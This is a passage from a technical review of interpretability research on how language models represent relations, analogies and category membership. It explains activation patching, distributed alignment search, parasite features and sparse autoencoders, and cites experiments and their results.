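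*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) shows why such comparisons are useful. The experiment patched in attention-head outputs recorded during step-by-step reasoning on 32 mathematical word problems. Patching in random numbers didn't reproduce the improvement, so disturbance alone wasn't enough. Outputs from a different problem still helped somewhat, so part of the benefit didn't depend on the problem's content. The same could be true of the patch into "as".

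### Heads that affect the answer and heads that represent the relation

Opiełka and colleagues asked whether the heads that affect a model's answer represent the relation independently of how the prompt presents it. They used seven relations:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Antonym | hot → cold |
| Category | apple → fruit |
| Cause | rain → wet |
| Synonym | big → large |
| Translation | house → maison |
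| Past tense | run → ran |
| Plural | cat → cats |

Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. In one multiple-choice question about antonyms, the word is "unveil", the options are "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal", and the answer is the letter d. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

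The first of two rankings of the attention heads used activation patching, averaged over all the relations and formats. Adding up the outputs of the top few heads gives a function vector, a list of numbers that can make a model carry out the task shown by the examples.

The second ranking used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, it takes three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the head's outputs for every pair of prompts.
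2. Give each pair a 1 if both prompts have the same relation and a 0 if they don't, whatever their formats.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the similarities and the ones and zeros.

Here is an invented example with four prompts, one open-ended and one multiple-choice prompt for each of two relations:

| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
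| Category open, category multiple-choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open, category open | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, category multiple-choice | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Antonym open, category multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, category open | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Head 1 produces similar outputs when the relation is the same, and its correlation is 0.83, the highest possible here. Head 2 produces similar outputs when the format is the same, and its correlation is −0.21. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations.

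In the real models, function vectors depended heavily on prompt format. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of its letter, so letter answers don't fully explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but retained some information about format.

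The two rankings selected almost entirely different heads:

| Model | Shared heads in the top 20 | Shared heads in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 13 |

The rankings overlap more than chance would predict. Each of the two largest models has 5,120 attention heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about two, fewer than the 6 and 13 observed. But most of the heads with the largest effects on the answer are not among those that represent the relation most consistently.

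Patching within a single format might have favoured heads tied to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also patched head outputs from clean prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. In Llama 3.1 70B, the five heads with the largest effects always included some of the top function-vector heads and none of the top concept-vector heads. Two of the six format combinations are weak evidence, however, because patching from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones never raised the probability of the right answer by more than 0.02 on average.

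### Steering the answer for "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues tested what the two kinds of vector do by adding them to a model's hidden state while it processed an ambiguous prompt. Each prompt mixed three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, with two English-to-French translations, and then gave another word. When the word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet".

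They took a vector v from antonym prompts in one format and added it to the last token's hidden state h at one layer:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push and was 10 for this model. The table shows the largest increases in probability, in percentage points:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
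| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore carried both the antonym relation and, in effect, an instruction to answer in French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model output an opening bracket. The concept vector favoured "sweet" in all three cases.

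The "salty" example is favourable because Opiełka and colleagues tuned the intervention strength and the number of heads on antonym prompts. Across 100 prompts for each relation, function vectors typically had larger effects when the formats matched, but these effects often disappeared when the formats differed. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

A further test applied the concept vector from English antonym prompts to prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. For "vivo" (alive), the target was "muerto" (dead). The vector pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms rather than English ones, which makes it less likely that the vector simply stores "English antonym". It seems to have strengthened the antonym relation while the prompt determined the language.

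### What the separation of heads means

These models may represent relations abstractly but answer using something less abstract, which is roughly how Opiełka and colleagues interpret their results. This would explain how a model might represent a relation and still fail when the format changes. It would also mean that finding an abstract relation in a model, with a probe or representational similarity analysis, is poor evidence that the model's answer depends on it.

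But the patching experiment could have missed a role for the concept-vector heads. Its corrupted prompts contain no consistent relation, so a head can score well only if it supplies the relation by itself. Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples, but they did have an effect when the prompt already contained the relation alongside a competing one. Heads that strengthen an existing relation would therefore score poorly even if the model normally relied on them. Patching one head at a time can also miss information that several heads carry together.

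Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept-vector heads might detect the relation, which the function-vector heads then turn into an answer, or the concept-vector heads might be a backup that normally does little. Disabling all the concept-vector heads at once on clean prompts would help to distinguish the two. If the function-vector heads rely on them to detect the relation, accuracy should fall and the function-vector heads' outputs should change. If the concept-vector heads are a backup, neither should change much.

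The mixture of relation and format in a function vector isn't necessarily a mistake. The model needs to know whether a question is multiple-choice to decide whether to write a word or a letter, even though this has no bearing on which word is the opposite of "salty". Format would be a spurious similarity only if it changed *which* answer the model chose, for example by making it treat two multiple-choice questions as having the same relation.

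In an earlier study of the Llama 3.1 models, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that a concept vector could represent the right relation while the model gave the wrong answer. This fits either explanation above, since a model could detect "antonym" and still not find the right antonym. The researchers also looked for the relations "previous" and "next" in ordinary lists, such as the days of the week, and in puzzles. In the puzzle ". a c . * b . d", the answer for "previous" is c, the nearest letter before the star. The models had no consistent representation of either relation across these tasks, which the researchers connect with language models' difficulties on letter-string problems. Their search covered only representations that a simple comparison of head outputs can detect, so the models might encode "next" in some other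 way.

### Following an ABA pattern

Patching gives stronger evidence when it makes the model produce an answer that neither prompt would normally lead to. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed such a test for Llama 3.1 70B. Their prompts contain arbitrary tokens in one of two patterns:

| Pattern | First example | Second example | To complete | Answer |
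|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac, ilege, iac | ptest, yi, ptest | ks, ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege, iac, iac | yi, ptest, ptest | ixe, ks | ks |

After two examples, the model completed the third correctly 95% of the time. Because the tokens are arbitrary, it can't rely on having seen them together in training. Yang and colleagues proposed that it solves the ABA prompt in three stages:

1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the third token of each example with the two before it. The second "iac" matches the first, so its state comes to contain the role A.
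2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* collect the roles of the third tokens at the end of the prompt. Both were A, so they predict another A.
3. In the later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token that has role A in the unfinished example, which is "ks".

The two prompts in the table end their examples with the same tokens and have the same answer, but the roles of those tokens differ. The second "iac" has role A in the ABA prompt and role B in the ABB prompt. Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of individual heads at the third tokens of the ABB examples into the ABA prompt. If a head carried only the token's identity, this should make no difference. If it carried the role, it should push the model towards completing the ABA prompt as if it were ABB, giving "ixe", which is wrong for both original prompts.

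They measured the effect with the scores that the model gives to candidate tokens before turning them into probabilities:

effect = [score(ixe) − score(ks)] after patching − [score(ixe) − score(ks)] before patching

If "ks" scored 12 and "ixe" scored 9 before patching, and "ks" scored 10 and "ixe" scored 11 afterwards, the effect would be 1 − (−3) = 4. Some early heads had the predicted effect at the third tokens, and some middle-layer heads had it at the end of the prompt. To find retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the pattern the same and swapped the tokens in the unfinished example. The heads that had an effect in this test were in later layers.

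Removing heads supported the same account. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero when the heads with the largest effects were disabled. Disabling random heads, or low-scoring heads from the same layers, did as much damage only when almost all of them were removed. Lee and colleagues did not make this kind of comparison when they patched into "as".

The heads' outputs also contained some information about the tokens, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. But a classifier trained to distinguish ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on entirely different tokens. The patching experiments also found all three kinds of head in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 model tested. The older GPT-2 models did poorly on the task, and the experiments found no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in them.

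The same three stages appeared in letter-string problems and in problems with synonyms and antonyms, but the individual heads were often different. For synonyms and antonyms, a head's importance for one relation did not reliably predict its importance for another, and the correlation was sometimes negative. Models may therefore use a similar procedure for several relations without having one set of heads for analogy in general.

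The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two scores. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors are not very abstract, but they changed the layout and language of the prompt, while Yang and colleagues changed the tokens and kept the layout fixed. Both findings can be true because a representation can be independent of the words and still depend on the format. Testing the ABA and ABB patterns as multiple-choice questions would show whether the roles also survive a change of format.

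### When models learn roles instead of words

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated why models learn to represent roles. They trained small transformers of about 90 million parameters each from scratch on prompts that contained one ABA or ABB example and an unfinished one.

To test for roles, they computed the average hidden state at the example's third token, once for ABA prompts and once for ABB prompts. In a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average at every layer, leaving the words unchanged. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gave the answer required by the other pattern. More varied training data led to higher flip rates:

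| What varied in training | Little variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50: 0% | 500: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The first row is the least informative, because models trained on only 200 prompts never learned to solve new ones. In the last row, every token always had the same role, so a model could learn that "iac" is an A and "yi" is a B without comparing any tokens. These models were almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but changing the role in their hidden states hardly affected their answers.

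Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that tokens that had always been A in training were now B. Models trained with fixed roles and only 100 different tokens failed on these prompts, but models with a larger vocabulary succeeded even if they were also trained with fixed roles.

In the failing models, a token's identity worked like the green sticker on the expensive cars. It determined the answer in training, so it was a relevant feature there by Davies's definition. It stopped being relevant when Li and Webb reversed the roles, and nothing in training could have indicated that it would. The models' accuracy on ordinary test prompts did not reveal the problem.

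The amount of training also mattered. Some models with small vocabularies first solved the task with a low flip rate and developed a high one only after much more training. Even a simple network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% when the data were varied enough, so the transformer design was not essential. The small transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not the symbolic induction or retrieval heads found in large language models, and they applied the pattern in a different way. The results therefore help explain how a model learns to identify a pattern, but not how large models learn to apply it.

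### Following a relation without judging its relevance

Together, these experiments are good evidence that some language models can detect a relation and apply it to new words, but they don't show that a model can determine whether the relation is relevant to a conclusion. Suppose a prompt lists a red car at $3,500, a blue car at $9,000 and another red car without a price. A model could match the two red cars by colour, retrieve the first one's price and answer $3,500. It would have applied an abstract pattern correctly while relying on a spurious similarity.

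Yang and colleagues' test measures abstraction well because its tokens are arbitrary, so the model can't use anything it knows about "iac" or "ks". For the same reason, the test can't involve judging relevance, which depends on background knowledge. The two examples establish the pattern, and no further fact could make it a bad guide to the third.

Opiełka and colleagues' ambiguous prompts offer a choice of two relations, but neither is more relevant than the other. "Sweet" continues the antonyms and "salé" continues the translations. The researchers chose "sweet" as the target to measure the effect of their vectors. In Lee and colleagues' problems, the model has to infer the relation from the first pair. The task doesn't require it to assess whether authorship is a good reason for a further conclusion about the two books.

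To test relevance by patching, researchers could keep the two cars the same and change the question, asking in one prompt what Bob's red car is worth and in another which touch-up paint it needs. They would then replace the hidden state at "red" with the state at "blue" from a matching prompt. If the model uses colour only where it is relevant, this would change the answer about paint but not the one about price. Replacing the state at "good condition" with one from "poor condition" should change the answer about price but not the one about paint. Each patch would replace the whole state, including any information besides colour or condition that the token had picked up from the rest of the prompt. Distributed alignment search tries to avoid this by swapping only the part of the state that plays the role of the feature being tested.

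## Isolating the feature an inference depends on

Robins are birds and are very similar to most other birds. If a language model is told that birds have some property and answers that robins have it too, its answer could depend on either feature. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tried to find out which in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, first by comparing models' answers and then with distributed alignment search.

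The question comes from psychology. In 1998 Steven Sloman reported that when people are told birds have some new property, they are more willing to conclude that robins have it than that penguins do, even though they agree that both are birds. Sloman concluded that people may rely on similarity instead of category membership.

Strictly speaking, an inference from birds to robins isn't an analogy, because a premise about birds already covers robins. But Rodriguez and colleagues also asked about pairs such as birds and bees, where the only reason to answer "Yes" is that the two are alike.

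### Shovels, hoses and spears

Rodriguez and colleagues started with 2,016 pairs of a category and one of its members. They paired each category with an equal number of non-members, choosing half for their similarity to the category and half for their dissimilarity. A typical question was "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" "Daxable" is an invented word, so the models can't have learned in training which things are daxable.

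They measured similarity in two ways. Both represent each thing as a list of numbers and take the cosine similarity of the two lists.

- *Word-sense similarity* uses lists that a language model produced from the contexts in which a word occurs. Each sense has its own list, so a bat that flies is separate from a bat that hits a ball.
- *SPoSE similarity* uses lists fitted to people's choices when they had to pick the odd one out of three things, such as a crow, a sparrow and a ship. The list for a category is the average of its members' lists.

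For each category, the more similar half of the items counted as high-similarity and the rest as low-similarity. Here are four questions about garden tools, with the answers of Gemma 2 9B:

| Are these daxable if garden tools are? | Garden tool? | SPoSE similarity | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovels | Yes | 0.83 (high) | 0.99 |
| Hoses | Yes | 0.72 (low) | 0.76 |
| Spears | No | 0.81 (high) | 0.55 |
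| Ham | No | 0.13 (low) | 0.01 |

The last column is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Gemma's answers don't fit a rule that uses only membership, which would have given shovels and hoses about the same probability. They also don't fit a rule that uses only SPoSE similarity, which would have given spears a higher probability than hoses.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models. They counted an answer as correct if the probability of "Yes" was above 0.5 for a member or below 0.5 for a non-member.

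| Model | Correct, word-sense | Correct, SPoSE | Correlation with word-sense similarity | Correlation with SPoSE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 79% | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 80% | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 86% | 79% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 85% | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The members were the same in both sets of questions, so the lower scores with SPoSE must come from the non-members. Non-members that people consider similar to a category misled the models more often than non-members that occur in similar text.

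The correlations exaggerate the role of similarity. Members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are, so even a model that used only membership would show a positive correlation. Comparisons within each group are more informative. On average, high similarity raised the probability of "Yes" in both groups, but membership had the larger effect. The average probability stayed mostly above 0.5 for members, even dissimilar ones, and rarely rose above 0.5 for non-members, even similar ones.

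The models' answers also depended on the property. When the premise said that birds were daxable and the question asked whether robins "have feps", the models correctly favoured "No" in 83% to 98% of cases.

### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search to test a hypothesis about the steps between a prompt and its answer. A researcher draws these steps as a causal graph. In Rodriguez and colleagues' graph, one step determines whether B is a kind of A, and the answer depends on the result. The method then looks for a part of the hidden state that plays the role of this step:

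1. Take a base prompt, such as one about vehicles and spinach, and a donor prompt, such as one about birds and robins.
2. Work out from the graph what the answer to the base prompt would be if the step had the donor's value. Spinach isn't a kind of vehicle, but a robin is a kind of bird, so the answer would change from "No" to "Yes".
3. Run the model on both prompts and save the hidden state at the same layer and the corresponding token.
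4. Rotate both states, which means describing them along new axes. Each new axis can combine many of the original numbers.
5. Replace the base prompt's values on some of the new axes with the donor's, rotate back, and let the model finish its answer.
6. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts, adjusting the rotation so that the model's answers come closer to those of the graph. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

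If R is the rotation and m is a list with a 1 for each axis to be swapped and a 0 for the others, the new state is

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_donor],

where ∘ means multiplying the lists number by number.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the new axes are u = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ and v = −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂. The base state (1, −2) has u = −1 and v = −2, while the donor state (2, 1) has u = 2 and v = −1. If u represents whether B is a kind of A, we replace only the base's u with the donor's, which gives u = 2 and v = −2. Rotating back gives the state (2.8, 0.4). Copying the donor's h₁ or h₂ directly into the base state would also have changed v.

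Researchers then test the rotation on new pairs of prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of pairs for which the model's answer after the swap matches the graph's:

swap accuracy = matching answers / pairs tested.

Rodriguez and colleagues used a version of the search from *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) that also learns how many axes to swap. For the 7-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues studied, one rotation has 16.8 million parameters. With that many parameters, the search may find a way to control the model's answer through a mechanism that the model itself doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues demonstrated this with untrained networks that performed at chance on their task. When the hidden layer was much larger than the input, the search could still raise swap accuracy above chance.

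### Testing on hoses after training on shovels

The experiments with distributed alignment search depend on a distinction between easy and hard questions. Membership and similarity suggest the same answer in an easy question, as they do for shovels and ham, but different answers in a hard one, as they do for hoses and spears.

| Design | Questions used to learn the rotation | Questions used to test it |
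|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Easy and hard | Easy and hard |
| Control | Easy and hard, with "chart" and "view" in place of "Yes" and "No" | The same |
| Ambiguous | Easy only | Easy, then hard |
| Unambiguous | Easy and hard | Hard only |

The balanced design tests whether the search can find any part of the hidden state that controls the answer. The control design repeats the search with two irrelevant words as the answers. If the search did equally well with those words, it would be forcing the model to produce certain outputs and revealing little about how the model reasons. Swap accuracy was always lower in the control design.

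In the ambiguous design, the search can succeed in training by finding either membership or similarity. Only the hard questions distinguish the two, because a rotation learned from shovels and ham should also work for hoses and spears if it picks out membership, but fail if it picks out similarity. In all four models, accuracy fell substantially on the hard questions wherever the researchers intervened, so the rotations had relied at least partly on similarity.

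This still leaves open whether the search chose similarity only because the easy questions allowed it. In the unambiguous design, the training questions include hoses and spears, so similarity alone is no longer enough. If accuracy on hard questions still drops, that suggests that the part of the hidden state that best tracks membership also responds to similarity. These are the best results for each model:

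| Model | Word-sense, all questions | Word-sense, hard only | SPoSE, all questions | SPoSE, hard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The drop understates the difference between easy and hard questions, because "all questions" includes the hard ones. With SPoSE, the test set had 671 easy questions and 347 hard ones. If success depends only on the donor question, Gemma 2 9B's scores of 0.85 overall and 0.67 on hard questions imply about 0.94 on easy ones.

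Even so, 0.67 is far above the score for a feature that only distinguished high from low similarity. Such a feature would get every hard question wrong and score 0, not 0.5. The results of the swaps usually matched membership, even when similarity predicted the opposite.

### Whether membership and similarity are entangled

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the two features are entangled, so that the part of the hidden state that carries membership also carries similarity. The models' ordinary answers leave little doubt that similarity affects them, but it is less clear that similarity acts through the same part of the hidden state as membership.

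Using similarity still helps on the balanced training questions. With SPoSE, 66% of the test questions were easy, so a rule based only on similarity would get 66% of them right, compared with 53% with word-sense similarity. If the training questions had about the same mixture, using similarity could help the search for a rotation with SPoSE but would hardly help with word-sense similarity. That could explain why the drop was much larger with SPoSE. SPoSE may also be closer to the kind of similarity that influences these models, as the correlations suggest. Learning the rotation from equal numbers of easy and hard questions would help distinguish these explanations.

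The drop may also reflect the models' own mistakes. Wu and colleagues point out that swap accuracy is mostly limited by how well the model does the task without a swap. In Rodriguez and colleagues' balanced design, swap accuracy was always within 0.04 of the model's ordinary accuracy. If a model wrongly answers "Yes" for spears, a swap that perfectly transfers its judgement about spears will also produce "Yes", and the researchers will count that as a failure. The model might be responding to similarity, or it might be wrong or unsure about what counts as a garden tool. We could check by first asking each model directly whether a hose is a garden tool, and keeping only the questions where it knows the answer.

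More seriously, the rotation itself may connect similarity to the answer. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, deliberately produced this error in Pythia 1B, a small language model. They invented a nonsensical grammar rule in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The model doesn't follow this rule, yet their search found a swap that made it appear to follow it.

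This can happen because the hidden state separately contains the subject's gender, g, and something that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, n. Suppose that g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and that n is 0 in both prompts. The search could choose a diagonal axis u = (g + n)/√2 and leave the other axis, v = (n − g)/√2, alone:

| | g | n | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt (man) | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
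| Donor prompt (woman) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Base prompt after swapping u | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The swap changes n from 0 to 1, although n was 0 in both prompts. The verb therefore changes because of how the axes were drawn, even if gender has no effect on verbs in the model's ordinary computation. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature.

The same thing could happen with the questions about garden tools. A model's hidden state may distinguish similar pairs from dissimilar ones without the model using that information, and another direction may push its answer towards "Yes". A direction that combines the two would make similarity appear to drive the answer. Rodriguez and colleagues' control might not catch this, because the model may have no comparable direction that pushes it towards "chart" rather than "view".

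There is no direct evidence that this happened. Sutter and colleagues prove that a rotation can produce a parasite feature under stricter conditions, but their experiments used slightly more flexible maps, and rotations alone had weaker effects. They also describe a useful check, which is to remove the part of the hidden state that seems to carry a feature and measure how well the model still performs. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a two-dimensional part that seemed to carry the 1 in sums such as 27 + 64. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed it. Rodriguez and colleagues don't report how removing the part that their search found affects a model's answers.

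Another possibility is that the swap transfers the two words and not the relation between them. Geiger and colleagues found a part of the hidden state in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Swapping this part worked 100% of the time, but the researchers could split it into one part for each word, and the swaps still worked 97% to 98% of the time. The original part therefore stored two words that the model could compare later. In a different network, which judged whether pairs of objects were equal, a similar split did no better than chance, so that network seems to have represented the relation itself. Rodriguez and colleagues don't report this test. If their swaps transfer "bird" and "robin" as separate words, similarity may affect the comparison in later layers.

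Rodriguez and colleagues provide some evidence against a feature that represents only similarity. Robins are as similar to birds as birds are to robins, so such a feature should work equally well when the question asks whether birds are daxable given that robins are. The researchers took swaps that had changed "No" to "Yes" and reversed the order of the words. In Gemma 2 9B, swaps at the last token of B then succeeded only 7% to 8% of the time. In Gemma 2 2B, they succeeded 71% to 77% of the time, but only 22% to 27% with a different prompt. The Gemma 2 9B result is hard to explain by similarity alone, though it would fit a feature that stores the two words.

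The swaps had little effect at A but a large effect at the last token of B, especially around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. At that point the model has processed both nouns but not the property at the end of the question, so the state can't already contain a final answer. It probably contains something about how the two nouns are related. Swaps also worked at the end of the prompt, but there they might just have transferred the answer "Yes".

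### A property that makes one feature relevant

An invented property gives no clue to which feature is relevant, so we can't call similarity spurious here, even if it is entangled with membership. If being daxable is like flying, which penguins can't do, it makes sense to be less confident that penguins are daxable than that robins are. But if it is like having feathers, penguins should be daxable too. For a spear or a bee, similarity may be the only evidence.

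Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They cite Heit and Rubinstein's finding that people rely on different similarities for different properties, and give two examples of their own. An anatomical property, such as having an ulnar artery, should carry over between mammals. A behavioural one, such as studying food before attacking, should carry over between predators. We could use such properties to design a test in which each feature is relevant to only one of two questions:

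| From tigers to | Both mammals? | Both predators? | Inference about the artery | Inference about hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves | Yes | Yes | Stronger | Stronger |
| Deer | Yes | No | Stronger | Weaker |
| Eagles | No | Yes | Weaker | Stronger |
| Pigeons | No | No | Weaker | Weaker |

Researchers would learn one rotation for "both mammals" from the anatomical questions and another for "both predators" from the behavioural ones. They would then try each swap on both kinds of question, using animals that weren't in the training pairs. If a model uses each feature only where it is relevant, swapping "both mammals" should change its conclusion about the artery but not the one about hunting, and swapping "both predators" should do the opposite. If overall similarity drives the answers, each swap should change both conclusions. A parasite feature that pushes the model towards "Yes"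 should also change both, so this design would help to expose one.

Researchers would also have to check that the model knows which of the animals hunt.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Distributed alignment search can only test features that a researcher has thought of. If a model priced Bob's car by the length of its description, a search for colour or condition wouldn't reveal that. Sparse autoencoders can help find features that nobody has proposed.

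Individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. According to a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, this is because models pack more features into their hidden states than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state h as a sum of features:

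h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a feature's fixed direction, each f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards the network for rebuilding h accurately and for keeping most activities at or near zero. After training, people or other language models name each feature by reading the passages where it is most active and checking which words it makes more likely.

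An attribution graph shows how such features contribute to one particular output. *Circuit tracing*, the method that produces it, replaces the part of each layer that reworks tokens separately with an approximation built from sparse features. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains, the nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the candidate next tokens. An edge measures how much one node contributes to another:

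contribution = activity of the first node × its effective weight on the second.

For example, if a feature for German cities has an activity of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on "Germany", it adds 2 to the score for "Germany".

These contributions hold only for that prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the method fixes the attention weights, along with other parts of the computation, at the values they had for the original prompt. This is a particular drawback for analogies. The graph can show what information an attention head copied from "Jane Austen", but not why the head attended to "Jane Austen". In Yang and colleagues' ABA patterns, finding the right token to attend to was a large part of the task.

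### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that sparse features could help to remove a spurious feature. It used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to build a classifier that labelled people as professors or nurses from short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting either profession or gender, just as Rodriguez and colleagues' search could succeed on easy questions by using either membership or similarity.

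Marks and colleagues then tried to remove the classifier's dependence on gender:

1. They estimated how much each sparse feature affected the classifier's accuracy, and kept the 67 most important.
2. They read passages in which each feature was active, and looked at which words it made more likely.
3. They judged that 55 of the 67 features had nothing to do with profession. Some, for example, promoted words associated with women.
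4. They set those 55 features to zero.
5. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier again on the original data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
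| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. After the removal and retraining, the classifier was therefore nearly as good as one trained on data in which gender didn't help predict profession. It did this without any labelled examples of female professors or male nurses.

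Removing individual numbers from the hidden states worked much less well. Marks and colleagues couldn't interpret these numbers, so they used the balanced data to pick the 55 that contributed most to recognising gender. After they removed these, accuracy for profession was 75.5% overall and 41.5% for the worst group.

The sparse features helped people find what the classifier was using, but people had to decide that gender was irrelevant. That was easy because the gender features are recognisable and gender is clearly a bad reason to call someone a nurse. It is harder to judge a feature whose relevance is in doubt, such as the curve of a mouse's tail in 1934.

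### Criticisms and improvements

Later work gave mixed results for sparse autoencoders. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well different methods find the part of a hidden state that plays a given role. One of its tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the individual numbers of the hidden state.

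The comparison favours distributed alignment search in one respect, since researchers tell it which variable to look for. Similarly, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that sparse autoencoder features learned without labels matched known concepts, such as "actor" being the subject of a sentence, less well than features trained to match them. A sparse autoencoder may therefore not have a separate feature for the similarity we care about.

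A high score on the benchmark also doesn't prove that a method has found the model's own feature. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on the benchmark, entries that used more flexible, non-linear maps made substantial improvements. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues object that distributed alignment search treats a well-fitting map as sufficient evidence for the hypothesis. They note that if the map can be arbitrarily flexible, any network can be made to fit any algorithm.

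Other researchers improved the removal of gender features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used sparse autoencoders specialised for rarer concepts and raised accuracy for profession by 1.7%. However, it chose the features using balanced labels, which Marks and colleagues had deliberately avoided. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task with three large language models. Its faster method, CircuitLasso, used fewer features and performed about as well as Marks and colleagues' procedure, or slightly better. People still identified the gender features by hand.

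Reading attribution graphs is slow because someone has to group hundreds of features into meaningful sets. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do this in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate fact, it produced a group for that fact in 97 of 100 prompts. *ADAG* (2026) also groups and describes the parts of a graph automatically, but it uses individual neurons instead of sparse features. These methods save time, but a well-named group can still be unnecessary for the model's answer or irrelevant to the question.

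### Analogies in Gemma 2 2B

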